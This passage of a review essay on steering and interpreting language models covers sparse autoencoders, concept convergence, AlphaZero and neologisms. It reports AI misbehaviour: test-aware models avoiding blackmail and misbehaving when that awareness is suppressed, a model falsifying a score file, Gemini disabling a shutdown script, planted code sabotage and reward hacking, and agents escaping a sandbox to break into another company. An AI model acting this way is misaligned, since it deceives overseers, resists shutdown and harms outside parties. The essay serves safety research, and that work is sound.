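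On AxBench, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the SAE score to 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. That is close to ReFT-r1 at layer 20 and better than it at layer 31, but still about half the score of prompting. The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report includes the effect of differences between their set-up and the original one. Their unfiltered scores were 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter added 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Each AxBench concept is paired with one feature, so removing a feature seems to remove its concept from the average. The filter identifies features that work, but it doesn't give an operator a good feature for the concepts it discards.

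Jørgensen and Hansen blame the labels more than the features. They took their labels from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag posts by topic, instead of having a language model write them. They matched each tag with features that fired on posts carrying it and kept the 50 best matches. On several of the site's forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so features with accurate labels may often have the expected effect without a separate test. However, the conditions were favourable, because the tags were common and simple and the strength was tuned for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one setting for all of them. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe feature steering as controlled damage that makes a model less useful in production.

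Steering with only the top-scoring features may not work best, even when the scoring method is good. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that features whose directions resembled a probe for the target behaviour steered about as well as the top-ranked ones. The paper suggests adding these neighbours to the selection, which may be pieces of a concept that the SAE has split, as happened with San Francisco.

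### Two features for green

Some features match on every usual description but have different effects. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) describes two features that were both active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Both fired on text about green and promoted words for green. Turning down one changed the answer to "red", while turning down the other did nothing.

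The two features differed in which later features they influenced. The first fed into features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green", while the second fed into features for the six-character codes that represent colours on web pages. When the researchers asked for green's code instead, turning down the second feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

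To test whether this information helps in general, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to have an effect. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random guessing gives 0.5. The usual descriptions scored 0.446, and adding the downstream connections improved this to 0.355. On these difficult cases, the usual descriptions were barely better than guessing and tracing one step of the circuit helped only somewhat, so an operator still has to turn a feature up or down to find out what it does.

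### Detecting harmful requests

An operator who wants to steer a model only when something is wrong also needs a way to detect that. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported that SAEs did worse than a much simpler method at detecting when a user of Gemma 2 9B wanted help with something harmful, including when the request came with a jailbreak. They tested the detectors on prompts and jailbreaks that were not used in training. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to put a harmful text in capital letters without acting on it.

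A linear probe on the original activations was almost perfect, even on the new prompts. The best single SAE feature did not fit even the training data well. A combination of about 20 features did, but it was clearly worse than the linear probe on new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team had expected the SAE features to work better on new prompts, because they thought a detector built from a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

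The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions, and it too did significantly worse on new prompts, so the SAE had evidently lost information about harmful intent. Because of this and negative results from other groups, the team gave SAE research a lower priority, though they still found SAEs useful for exploring data and noticing flaws in it.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the comparison did not test whether SAEs were complete, because even a perfect SAE might not make detectors built from a few features generalise better than ordinary probes. His objection is a good reply to the results for small sets of features, but it doesn't explain why probes got worse when they used the whole reconstruction. That result is direct evidence that an SAE can miss something an operator would care about. It is equally good evidence that other methods can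 find what the SAE missed, since the linear probe found it from labelled examples.

A direction that detects a concept may not work for steering the model. A commenter on the DeepMind post recalled experiments from 2023 in which linear probes classified text well but their directions were useless for steering, while differences between average activations worked for both. Shone and Dunlap report in their second post that neurons steer about as well as trained methods but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers. An operator may therefore need one set of directions for monitoring and another for control.

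### Whether better coverage improves steering

If unread computation set the limit on control, methods that capture more of a model should steer it better. In the closest thing to a systematic test, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three small models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE on how well its features' descriptions predicted when the features fired, and on how well the features steered the model.

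The rankings of SAEs by description quality and by steering performance agreed only weakly, with a Kendall coefficient of about 0.30. If we ignore ties, this means that the SAE with the better descriptions was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much turning them up changed the model's confidence in its next word. This improved steering by about 53% on average compared with Arad and colleagues' output score. Among these features, better descriptions were no longer associated with better steering. Readable features may still be easier to choose and use safely, but readability seems to contribute little to how strongly they steer.

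The evidence on variance coverage is more indirect. Jørgensen and Hansen found that very sparse SAEs steered about as well as less sparse ones, although an SAE with fewer active features generally reconstructs less. Neurons only matched trained methods, even though they account for an MLP's output exactly. In the spelling task, Chanin and colleagues got better edits from smaller dictionaries than from larger ones. Anthropic thought a larger SAE might have features with fewer side effects, but did not test this in the bias study.

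Better reconstruction may also not produce the right features. In an artificial test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of a separate study on classification, likewise concludes that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

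None of these results shows control rising in step with coverage, which the strict ceiling claim predicts, but they don't fully refute the claim either. AxBench takes its concepts from features that an SAE has already found, so it can't show how well other methods steer towards concepts that the SAE has missed. The language-steering test described earlier comes closer to testing this, but it compared labelled directions and SAE features at different layers.

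### What a fixed push cannot do

Steering would have limits even if people could read every feature. Adding a constant multiple of a direction moves an activation by the same amount in every context. An operator could use a one-sentence prompt to ask the model to be blunter with experts and gentler with beginners. If bluntness were a single linear score, steering that made the model blunter with experts would also make it blunter with beginners by the same amount.

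An operator could get around this by making the steering depend on another feature, such as one that detects an expert user. Anthropic lists such conditional steering among the ideas it had not yet tried. An error in either the detector or the steered feature could spoil the result. LoReFT's edit also varies with the activation, which may help explain why it did better than a fixed direction on AxBench.

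Models can also have several routes to the same behaviour. Suppose a model flatters the user if either of two internal signals is above 1, and both are at 2. Turning either one down to 0 on its own changes nothing, so someone testing them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, though turning both down to 0 would stop the flattery. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that such redundant routes can make a feature look dispensable even though the model uses it.

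A harder case is compensation, where the second signal starts at 0.5 and rises to 2 only after the operator removes the first. Tracing the unedited model would not reveal the second signal's role, because the signal is still too weak to matter. The operator would have to keep editing and retracing the model until the behaviour stopped. Compensation would make control harder even if both signals had perfect labels.

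*Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, a proposal from November 2026, would measure several of these limits separately. It would test whether an intervention can reach a chosen target, whether reversing it reverses the effect, how the effect changes with strength, what happens to other behaviours, and whether the intervention works on new inputs. In another test, a controller would repeatedly read the result and adjust the strength, much as the operator did in the earlier flattery example. The score would depend on how close the controller gets to the target and how many readings it needs.

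### Labels instead of features

Directions found from labelled data can work where an SAE has missed something, as the linear probe for harmful intent did. But this method still requires a human concept, which people use to label the data instead of the features.

Examples also have to separate the target from everything that usually accompanies it. Marks describes a case where this could be very difficult, in which one model says what it believes is correct and another says what it expects the human to believe is correct. The two models behave identically on every example that the people writing the labels get right. If they get them all right, subtracting averages or training a probe gives no direction that reliably distinguishes honesty from agreement. Features might still help if someone could recognise one that represents the human's opinion and turn it down.

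Marks and others used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to correct a classifier that relied on gender when it was supposed to judge something else. They removed the features related to gender without using any data that isolated gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, so the result was weaker evidence for SAEs than it first appeared. Another commenter doubted that researchers would often lack data that isolates a concept if they put as much effort into collecting it as they do into interpretability. The disagreement is about how often people can write examples that isolate what they want to control. Labelled directions currently seem the better choice when people can write such examples, but an SAE at least offers candidate features to inspect when they can't.

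### Average success and reliable suppression

Most of these experiments tested whether steering can introduce a topic, which is the easiest of the three kinds of control. Their results are averages, which can hide failures. An average AxBench score of 1 could mean that every response earned 1, or that half earned 2 and half earned 0. The second result might be acceptable to someone who wants occasional stories about baseball, but not to someone trying to stop a model from deceiving people.

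In the bias study, which comes closest to testing suppression, changing a single feature reduced anti-immigration answers from 25% to nearly zero. That is impressive, but ten sampled answers per question are too few to show that a behaviour has gone. A model that gives a biased answer to a question 26% of the time will still give ten acceptable answers in a row about 5% of the time. A much larger sample would rule out a rate that high, but could still miss a failure that occurs only on an unusual prompt. DeepMind's experiment used jailbreaks to test detection, but didn't test whether a steered model would resist them.

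In a test by Goel and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 played an assistant that was about to be shut down and had found evidence of an affair that it could use to blackmail the person responsible for the shutdown. The model normally recognised the scenario as a test and refused to take part. The researchers then turned up several features related to desperation, one at a time. Only one made the model resort to blackmail, and its downstream connections suggested acting on desperation rather than merely discussing it. Turning up that one feature was enough to cause the behaviour, but an operator who wanted to prevent it would have to know which of the similar features mattered and rule out every other way of reaching the same decision.

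## Concepts that have no human name

Almost every dial described so far depended on a concept people already had, which someone either recognised in a feature's label or used to sort examples. A model that outperforms people at some task may use concepts that nobody has named. An operator would then have no label to look for and might not know which examples to collect. Researchers disagree about how common such concepts will become as models improve.

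### Rival predictions

Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, describes a curve that Olah, a pioneer of interpretability research, used to show how readable models are as they get stronger. Very simple models, such as linear regressions with one coefficient per input, are easy to read. Somewhat stronger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. Concepts become clearer as models improve further. Olah had seen this in image classifiers, where InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. Olah expected the trend to last until about human-level performance, after which models would use concepts that were still crisp but increasingly alien.

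If alien concepts stay crisp, researchers might still find directions for them and lack only the labels. Hubinger suspected that readability falls at the end of the curve only because a human is reading unaided, and that a person with help from AI systems might keep up.

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis predicts the opposite. Most details of a tree make no difference to anything far away from it, and the few that do fit into a compact summary. On this view, the structure of the world favours certain summaries, so people and neural networks that learn about the same world should arrive at much the same concepts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It reports that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances between inputs in one kind of model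 match those in the other more closely.

Olah's curve would gain support if experts could describe a shrinking share of features in models past human level, even though the features stayed stable and had consistent effects. Natural abstractions would gain support if separately trained superhuman systems shared features that experts recognised or quickly learned. The Platonic hypothesis is harder to connect to human understanding, because models could share concepts that no person has. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a test that includes people. If human brains share the common representation, larger models should match recordings of brain activity more closely.

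### Tests across model sizes

To compare two models, researchers give both the same inputs and score how similarly the models' activations arrange those inputs. They often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and keep the best score. Two models with 20 layers each have 400 pairs of layers to compare, and two with 80 layers each have 6,400. The best of 6,400 chance scores will usually be higher than the best of 400, so larger models can look more alike just by chance.

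Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by estimating the scores expected by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the correction largely removed the rise in overall similarity with model size. But the nearest neighbours of each input still matched more between larger models. For example, one model might place "wolf" at a distance of 1 from "dog" and "car" at 10, while another places them at 1 and 2. In both, "wolf" is the nearest neighbour of "dog", but the distances to "car" differ.

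The correction is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting the best score over many layers can remove a trend, so it treats overall convergence as an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, warns that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious correlation.

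The similarities between models may also occur where they are less useful to an operator. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models were alike mostly in the layers that process the input, before the model selects an answer, and were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained models with random weights had a similarity score of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Training therefore made the models less alike, and much of their similarity seems to come from their shared design.

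These results support some convergence in how models group their inputs, but they say little about the concepts models reason with. The number of neurons a model needs rises with its size, which means there is more to read but doesn't show how different the concepts are from ours. Language models also learn from human writing, and that alone may explain any concepts they share with us. A better test of whether models form concepts we lack is a game-playing system that has never seen a human game and beats every human player.

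### Human concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search procedure uses both to explore possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in the network.

The researchers wrote each chess concept as a function that gives a number for any position, such as 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They used 116 concepts of their own and parts of the scoring function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. For each concept, they trained a linear probe to predict the number from AlphaZero's activations, using up to 100,000 positions from human games, and tested it on other positions. They repeated this for every layer and for versions of the network saved during training.

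Many human concepts were readable. Most were hard to predict until about training step 32,000 of 1 million, after which accuracy rose quickly. McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of positions from the difference between the two sides' counts of each type of piece. The implied piece values approached those that beginners learn. However, a probe can show only that a concept is readable, not that AlphaZero uses it.

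The probes usually stopped improving about halfway through the network. Later layers may be choosing a move, or computing concepts that were not on the list. When McGrath and colleagues split the activations into parts without using human labels, they could not explain most of the parts in later layers. Stockfish's measures of threats and material also became harder to read from the activations late in training. This fits the falling part of Olah's curve. But Stockfish's formulas are crude, and AlphaZero may have replaced them with better versions that a grandmaster would recognise.

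McGrath and colleagues could suggest why one human concept, Stockfish's overall score, did not quite fit AlphaZero's network. A probe for the score made some of its largest errors on 12 positions that it rated too highly for White. In all of them, White could capture Black's queen in an exchange of pieces. The researchers think the network has to look ahead a little because AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, whereas Stockfish searches further in such positions. An operator who labelled this direction "Stockfish's score" would be roughly right on most positions but badly wrong on these.

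Retraining AlphaZero also changed some of its preferences. In one well-known opening, two of four training runs gave the same reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two favoured a different reply almost as strongly. Many experts consider the two replies equally good. Systems with the same design and task can therefore settle on different choices, though this does not show that they learned different concepts.

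### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that human players lack. They first found positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for a vector v that satisfied

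v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation after move t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in a worse line. Suppose the preferred line has activations (2, 1) and (3, 1), and the worse line has (1, 1) and (1, 2). The vector (1, 0) meets the condition at both moves, but (0, 1) fails at the second. The researchers favoured vectors with few nonzero entries. They reversed the inequality for concepts that a plan is meant to avoid.

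This produced many candidates, which they filtered in two steps:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, and compared this with training on random positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** They compared AlphaZero's activations on positions from its own games with its activations on positions from human games. They kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games rebuilt its vector more accurately. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that were left.

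Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first step and 17 would pass both.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried puzzles based on these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
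| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The overall success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Whole-number changes with the same average and the same split between rises, ties and falls have a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, instead of the 7 implied by the reported figures.

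The study also had no comparison group of players who studied unrelated AlphaZero games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that the first round may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves in general. They call the result a proof of concept. It is reasonable evidence that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas, but it can't show what share they can learn, because the researchers had already discarded every concept they could not teach to another network.

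In an example of one concept the players were learning, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The detour weakened the opponent's king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first and two of four afterwards. The concept combined familiar elements in an unfamiliar way, and Schut and colleagues say their own description of it may be incomplete.

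*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a longer preprint of the study, also reports that adding a small amount of a concept's vector to AlphaZero's activations helped it solve more puzzles on that concept. These vectors came from strategic themes that people had already named, so the test does not establish that the new concepts can be strengthened in the same way, although the procedure does not require a concept to have a name.

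### New words as dials

With language models, people could try to give an unfamiliar concept a name. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that humans and machines divide the world into different concepts, and that ordinary words hide the difference. If researchers call a neuron a "sentiment neuron", they may assume it tracks what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that they still have to find out what the neuron tracks. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also doubt that larger models will automatically converge on human concepts, since a system that can do what people can't is likely to have concepts that differ more from human ones.

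Suppose an operator wants more of a quality that a stronger AI system can score but nobody can describe. They collect pairs of answers, one scored high and one scored low, and add a new word, "~q", to the model's vocabulary. Training changes only the embedding of "~q" (the list of numbers that represents the word at the model's input), until the request "Give me a ~q answer" makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The operator can then ask for "a ~q answer" or "a short ~q answer". If they leave the word out, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

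Every layer processes the new word along with the rest of the prompt, so the word can have different effects in different contexts, unlike a constant push on one layer. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on Google's Gemma 3 4B with seven simple concepts. They measured how far each word closed the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples. For flattery, normal answers scored 1.6 out of 10 and the examples 8.5. Answers with the new word scored about 8.7, closing 103% of the gap. The average for the seven concepts was 92%, and the lowest was 36%, for long answers.

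*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) found that new words also did better than LoRA, one of the methods in the AxBench comparison, when both used the same data and settings.

Most of these concepts already had names. One that didn't was the quality an answer has when Google's stronger Gemini model assigns it a higher probability than a reference answer. When the prompt contained the new word for this quality, 67% of answers had it, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. This is good evidence that an operator can adjust a quality that they can measure but can't put into ordinary words.

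### What the user of a new word would not know

The word for probable answers also made 63% of answers short. When Hewitt and colleagues asked for answers that were both probable and full of numbers, only 4% were short, so the word did not simply mean "short". But only 24% of the answers to that combined request were probable. The operator can often use the word to control the model, but doesn't know which properties it changes or why it works less well in some combinations.

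The training pairs can cause this kind of confusion. If 950 of 1,000 high-scoring answers are the shorter answer in their pair, a word that means only "short" will fit 95% of the pairs. The operator could add pairs of equal length, but only if they suspect that length is the problem.

They can also ask the model what the word means. Hewitt and colleagues did this, then tested each description by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, nearly as much as the words themselves. But a description can have the right effect without being accurate. One word was learned from examples of incorrect answers, but its description was an instruction to produce random words, misspellings and refusals. This description closed 127% of the gap, even though it would mislead a reader about the training examples. Natural language autoencoders have a similar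 weakness, since false text can still allow a good reconstruction.

Some explanations work on models but make no sense to people. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced single-sentence answers. Few people would guess that "lack" means "brief", but asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4. Park and colleagues found that a model sometimes explained a new word with other words it had made up.

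Comparing a learned token's embedding with those of ordinary words helps only a little in working out what the token means. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026), the ordinary word closest to a learned token for answering in French was "French", with a cosine similarity of 0.44 to 0.52. Squaring these figures shows that only 19% to 27% of the token's squared length lies along the direction of that word.

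Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried to capture one of Gemma's own concepts. They had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a new word on the best and worst ones. When they asked for "extremely [new word]" responses, the answers averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The difference is small, partly because Gemma gave most answers a 4. The outputs were still informative, because a request for the opposite could produce a refusal, which was often the kind of answer Gemma rated lowest.

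Like any prompt, a new word works only if the model responds to it. Operators also can't use it to find out whether the model is using the concept when the word is absent. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) instead uses a new word to influence what a model learns. Developers train the word to stand for an unwanted trait, then use it as the whole system prompt during later training so that the model associates the trait with the word. They remove the word before deployment. This may help with traits that are hard to describe, but developers still have to know that the traits exist.

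### Models that teach their users

An operator might learn more from a conversation with a model than from a word or a set of puzzles. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study could not ask why AlphaZero had rejected their moves. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose models that keep track of what a user knows and adapt their explanations to it. In their hypothetical example, a chess model introduces a concept called "super_chess_37", designs puzzles at the player's level and answers questions.

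Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviours, so they consider direct inspection a better fit for high-stakes safety work. They suggest combining the two by asking a model to explain itself while researchers alter its activations. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers could see inside it. They have not tested this combination, and progress would be hard to measure because users and conversations differ. Testing users on puzzles with known answers, like those in the chess study, would at least show whether they had learned something or only felt that they had.

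People can also understand what a model writes even when they can't read its activations. A mathematical proof, for example, uses a language that mathematicians already share, so being able to follow one is little evidence that anyone could read the activations that produced it.

### How much people need to learn

Some machine concepts have no human name, but people can learn to recognise them by studying enough examples. They can then name the concept and turn it up or down inside the model like any other. AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre may be one of these, although two correct answers out of four are weak evidence. Such concepts delay control until someone finds them, but they don't limit it permanently.

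People may be able to learn other concepts only roughly. One in the preprint involves gaining space and active pieces while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but missed a subtle follow-up. In a later puzzle, the same player rejected AlphaZero's move because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material. An operator with this level of understanding could often cause a behaviour, and perhaps suppress it in ordinary cases, but could not guarantee that it would never occur, because they would not know where their version of the concept differed from the model's.

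It is less clear whether some concepts are beyond human learning altogether. The grandmaster study can't settle this, because it kept only teachable concepts and gave the players limited time. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim point to prompts in which changing one meaningless word drastically changes a model's response. Nobody yet knows how to reason about this effect, which might reflect a concept alien to humans or just a flaw in the model.

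An operator could adjust even a concept that humans can't learn, because they need only a direction or a new word for it and a way to measure the result. In chess, they can strengthen the concept and see whether the system wins more games. Measuring the result would be much harder if the system were planning a country's economy over decades, because the operator might be unable to tell whether the new plan was better or whether the change had done harm elsewhere. They could ask another AI system to judge, as Hubinger's suggestion of AI assistance implies, but their control would then depend on whether they could trust that system.

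## How developers use interpretability on deployed models

Companies that release language models have to act on a partial understanding of how they work, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published accounts of doing so. Their researchers mostly read a model's internals to find out why it behaved a certain way, and turn features up or down to test an explanation. Neither account describes a readable feature as the main way of controlling a released product.

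### Tracing a fault to the training data

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. During the pre-release audit, Anthropic's researchers investigated with an NLA, a tool that describes a model's activations in prose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions suggested Claude had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English.

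In one conversation, the word "vodka" in the prompt does not seem to have caused the model's switch to Russian. The NLA's text referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations that switched to five different languages, the NLA's explanations consistently referred to the right language well before the model wrote in it.

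This led the team to the training data, where they found prompts translated into English with responses still in the original language. Anyone can inspect those examples, so the finding doesn't depend on trusting the NLA, which often gets details wrong. A developer can then fix the fault by correcting the data and training again, without needing a way to adjust "Russian" inside the model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a problem with a known answer. AI agents had to work out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved badly. Agents with an NLA were better at finding the root cause than agents with other tools, and could find it without seeing the data that produced the misalignment.

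### Suspicions the model does not mention

NLA readings also indicated that Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. No one can check this directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the readings changed as they would if they were accurate. Suspicion appeared in the readings more often for test conversations than for real ones, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

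These checks are good evidence that the NLA detects something related to suspicion, but they can't show how much it misses. Suppose it reports suspicion in 30% of test conversations and 3% of real ones. It would pass the checks if the model were suspicious in exactly those shares of conversations, but also if the model were suspicious in 60% and 6% of them and the NLA detected half the cases.

The J-lens, which lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, gave researchers a way to test whether a model's suspicion that a scenario is staged affects its behaviour. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 a test much like Goel and colleagues' blackmail scenario, in which an assistant facing shutdown learns of an affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened blackmail in this scenario, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. The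 lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" as the model read about the affair. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything.

The researchers then turned off the J-lens patterns associated with recognising a test, including those for "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". When they ran the test again, the model threatened blackmail some of the time. Its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on recognising that the situation was staged.

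*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing alignment tests before its release. When Anthropic's team subtracted a steering direction for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to roughly 8%.

The 8% is the rate on these tests, not in ordinary use. The steering only partly removed the model's suspicion, so the rate could be higher for a model with no suspicion. Steering can also impair a model's judgement, so it may have caused some of the misbehaviour itself. Removing unrelated patterns of the same strength helps to check for this, because it should produce similar misbehaviour only if general damage is the cause.

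The J-lens experiment also depended on people recognising the relevant words. If part of the model's suspicion had no single word in the vocabulary, the researchers could have left that part active without knowing.

### Signs of bad intent

In another case from the Opus 4.6 audit, the researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The lens showed "realistic" as the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. The altered file alone proves what the model did. The words from the lens bear on whether the model understood that the edit was deceptive, but Anthropic says only that "realistic" likely reflects an intent to make the data look plausible. "Manipulation" is ambiguous because it can also mean ordinary handling of data.

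Testing the lens on models with built-in faults provides a firmer check. Anthropic's researchers trained one model in a way that led it to write subtly sabotaged code. The lens showed "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" at the start of the model's responses to ordinary coding requests, even where the code looked unremarkable. It showed nothing similar in an unmodified model. Gurnee and colleagues also found "reward" and "bias" in a second model, trained to exploit biases in the systems that score answers during training.

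In both cases the researchers already knew the fault was there, so they could tell that the lens had revealed it. Auditors of a new model have no list of known faults to check the lens's results against.

### What the audits could have missed

Checking a finding with a second method guards against false alarms, but it gives little information about problems that both methods missed. Ecologists use the overlap between two surveys to estimate how many animals neither survey counted, and auditors could try the same with problems in a model. Suppose one method finds 12 problems, another finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second method found half of the first method's problems, so its 10 may be half of all the problems, for a total of 20. The two lists contain 16 different problems, which would leave 4 that neither method found.

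This estimate assumes that each method is equally likely to catch any problem, whether or not the other has caught it. The J-lens and NLAs both produce words, and people choose which words to follow up. Both methods would therefore tend to miss problems that are hard to put into words, which would make the estimate too low. Case studies don't allow even this calculation, because they don't list everything each method found.

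### Reasoning that models do not write down

Developers can often learn what a model is doing without looking inside it, because many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Nanda and colleagues describe how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read its written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

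Monitoring a model's written reasoning becomes less reliable as models do more of their reasoning internally. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Investigators of serious incidents do not yet routinely read models' internals. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that METR's 91-page report never uses the words "activation" or "interpretability", and that METR could not query the main model involved.

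Henry thinks one reason is that the tools are immature, citing the DeepMind team's view that most existing techniques struggle with large models acting over long periods in complex environments. But OpenAI said its usual monitor of written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

### Why two teams changed direction

DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving practical safety problems, partly because of its experience with SAEs. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged progress largely by the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Nanda and colleagues say they did not know what anyone could do with a lower error that was still above zero, and they considered perfect reconstruction highly unrealistic.

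They learned more from what they call proxy tasks, which stand in for a real safety goal and have a measurable result. One such task is finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. They now recommend starting with the simplest methods that might work, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning.

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's team described its own change of priorities. Lindsey cites the decline in written reasoning and a growing need to investigate misbehaviour. Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. Explaining such cases often requires knowing what the model was considering when it acted. The team also wants to inspect activations directly to catch misalignment during training and in deployment.

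DeepMind's change reflects both how much of a model's computation it thinks people can understand and what it chose to prioritise. Nanda and colleagues say near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach, though they can't rule out achieving it with more time and investment. They also disagree among themselves about how much undirected basic research the field should do. Anthropic's stated reasons are mostly about urgency.

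Both teams assume, for practical purposes, that the unread part of a model doesn't limit how much developers can control it. Nanda and colleagues, for example, credit the field's successes to "highly-incomplete but useful understanding". This assumption is reasonable for diagnosing faults, but it gives developers no way to guarantee that a behaviour is absent.

### The case for full understanding

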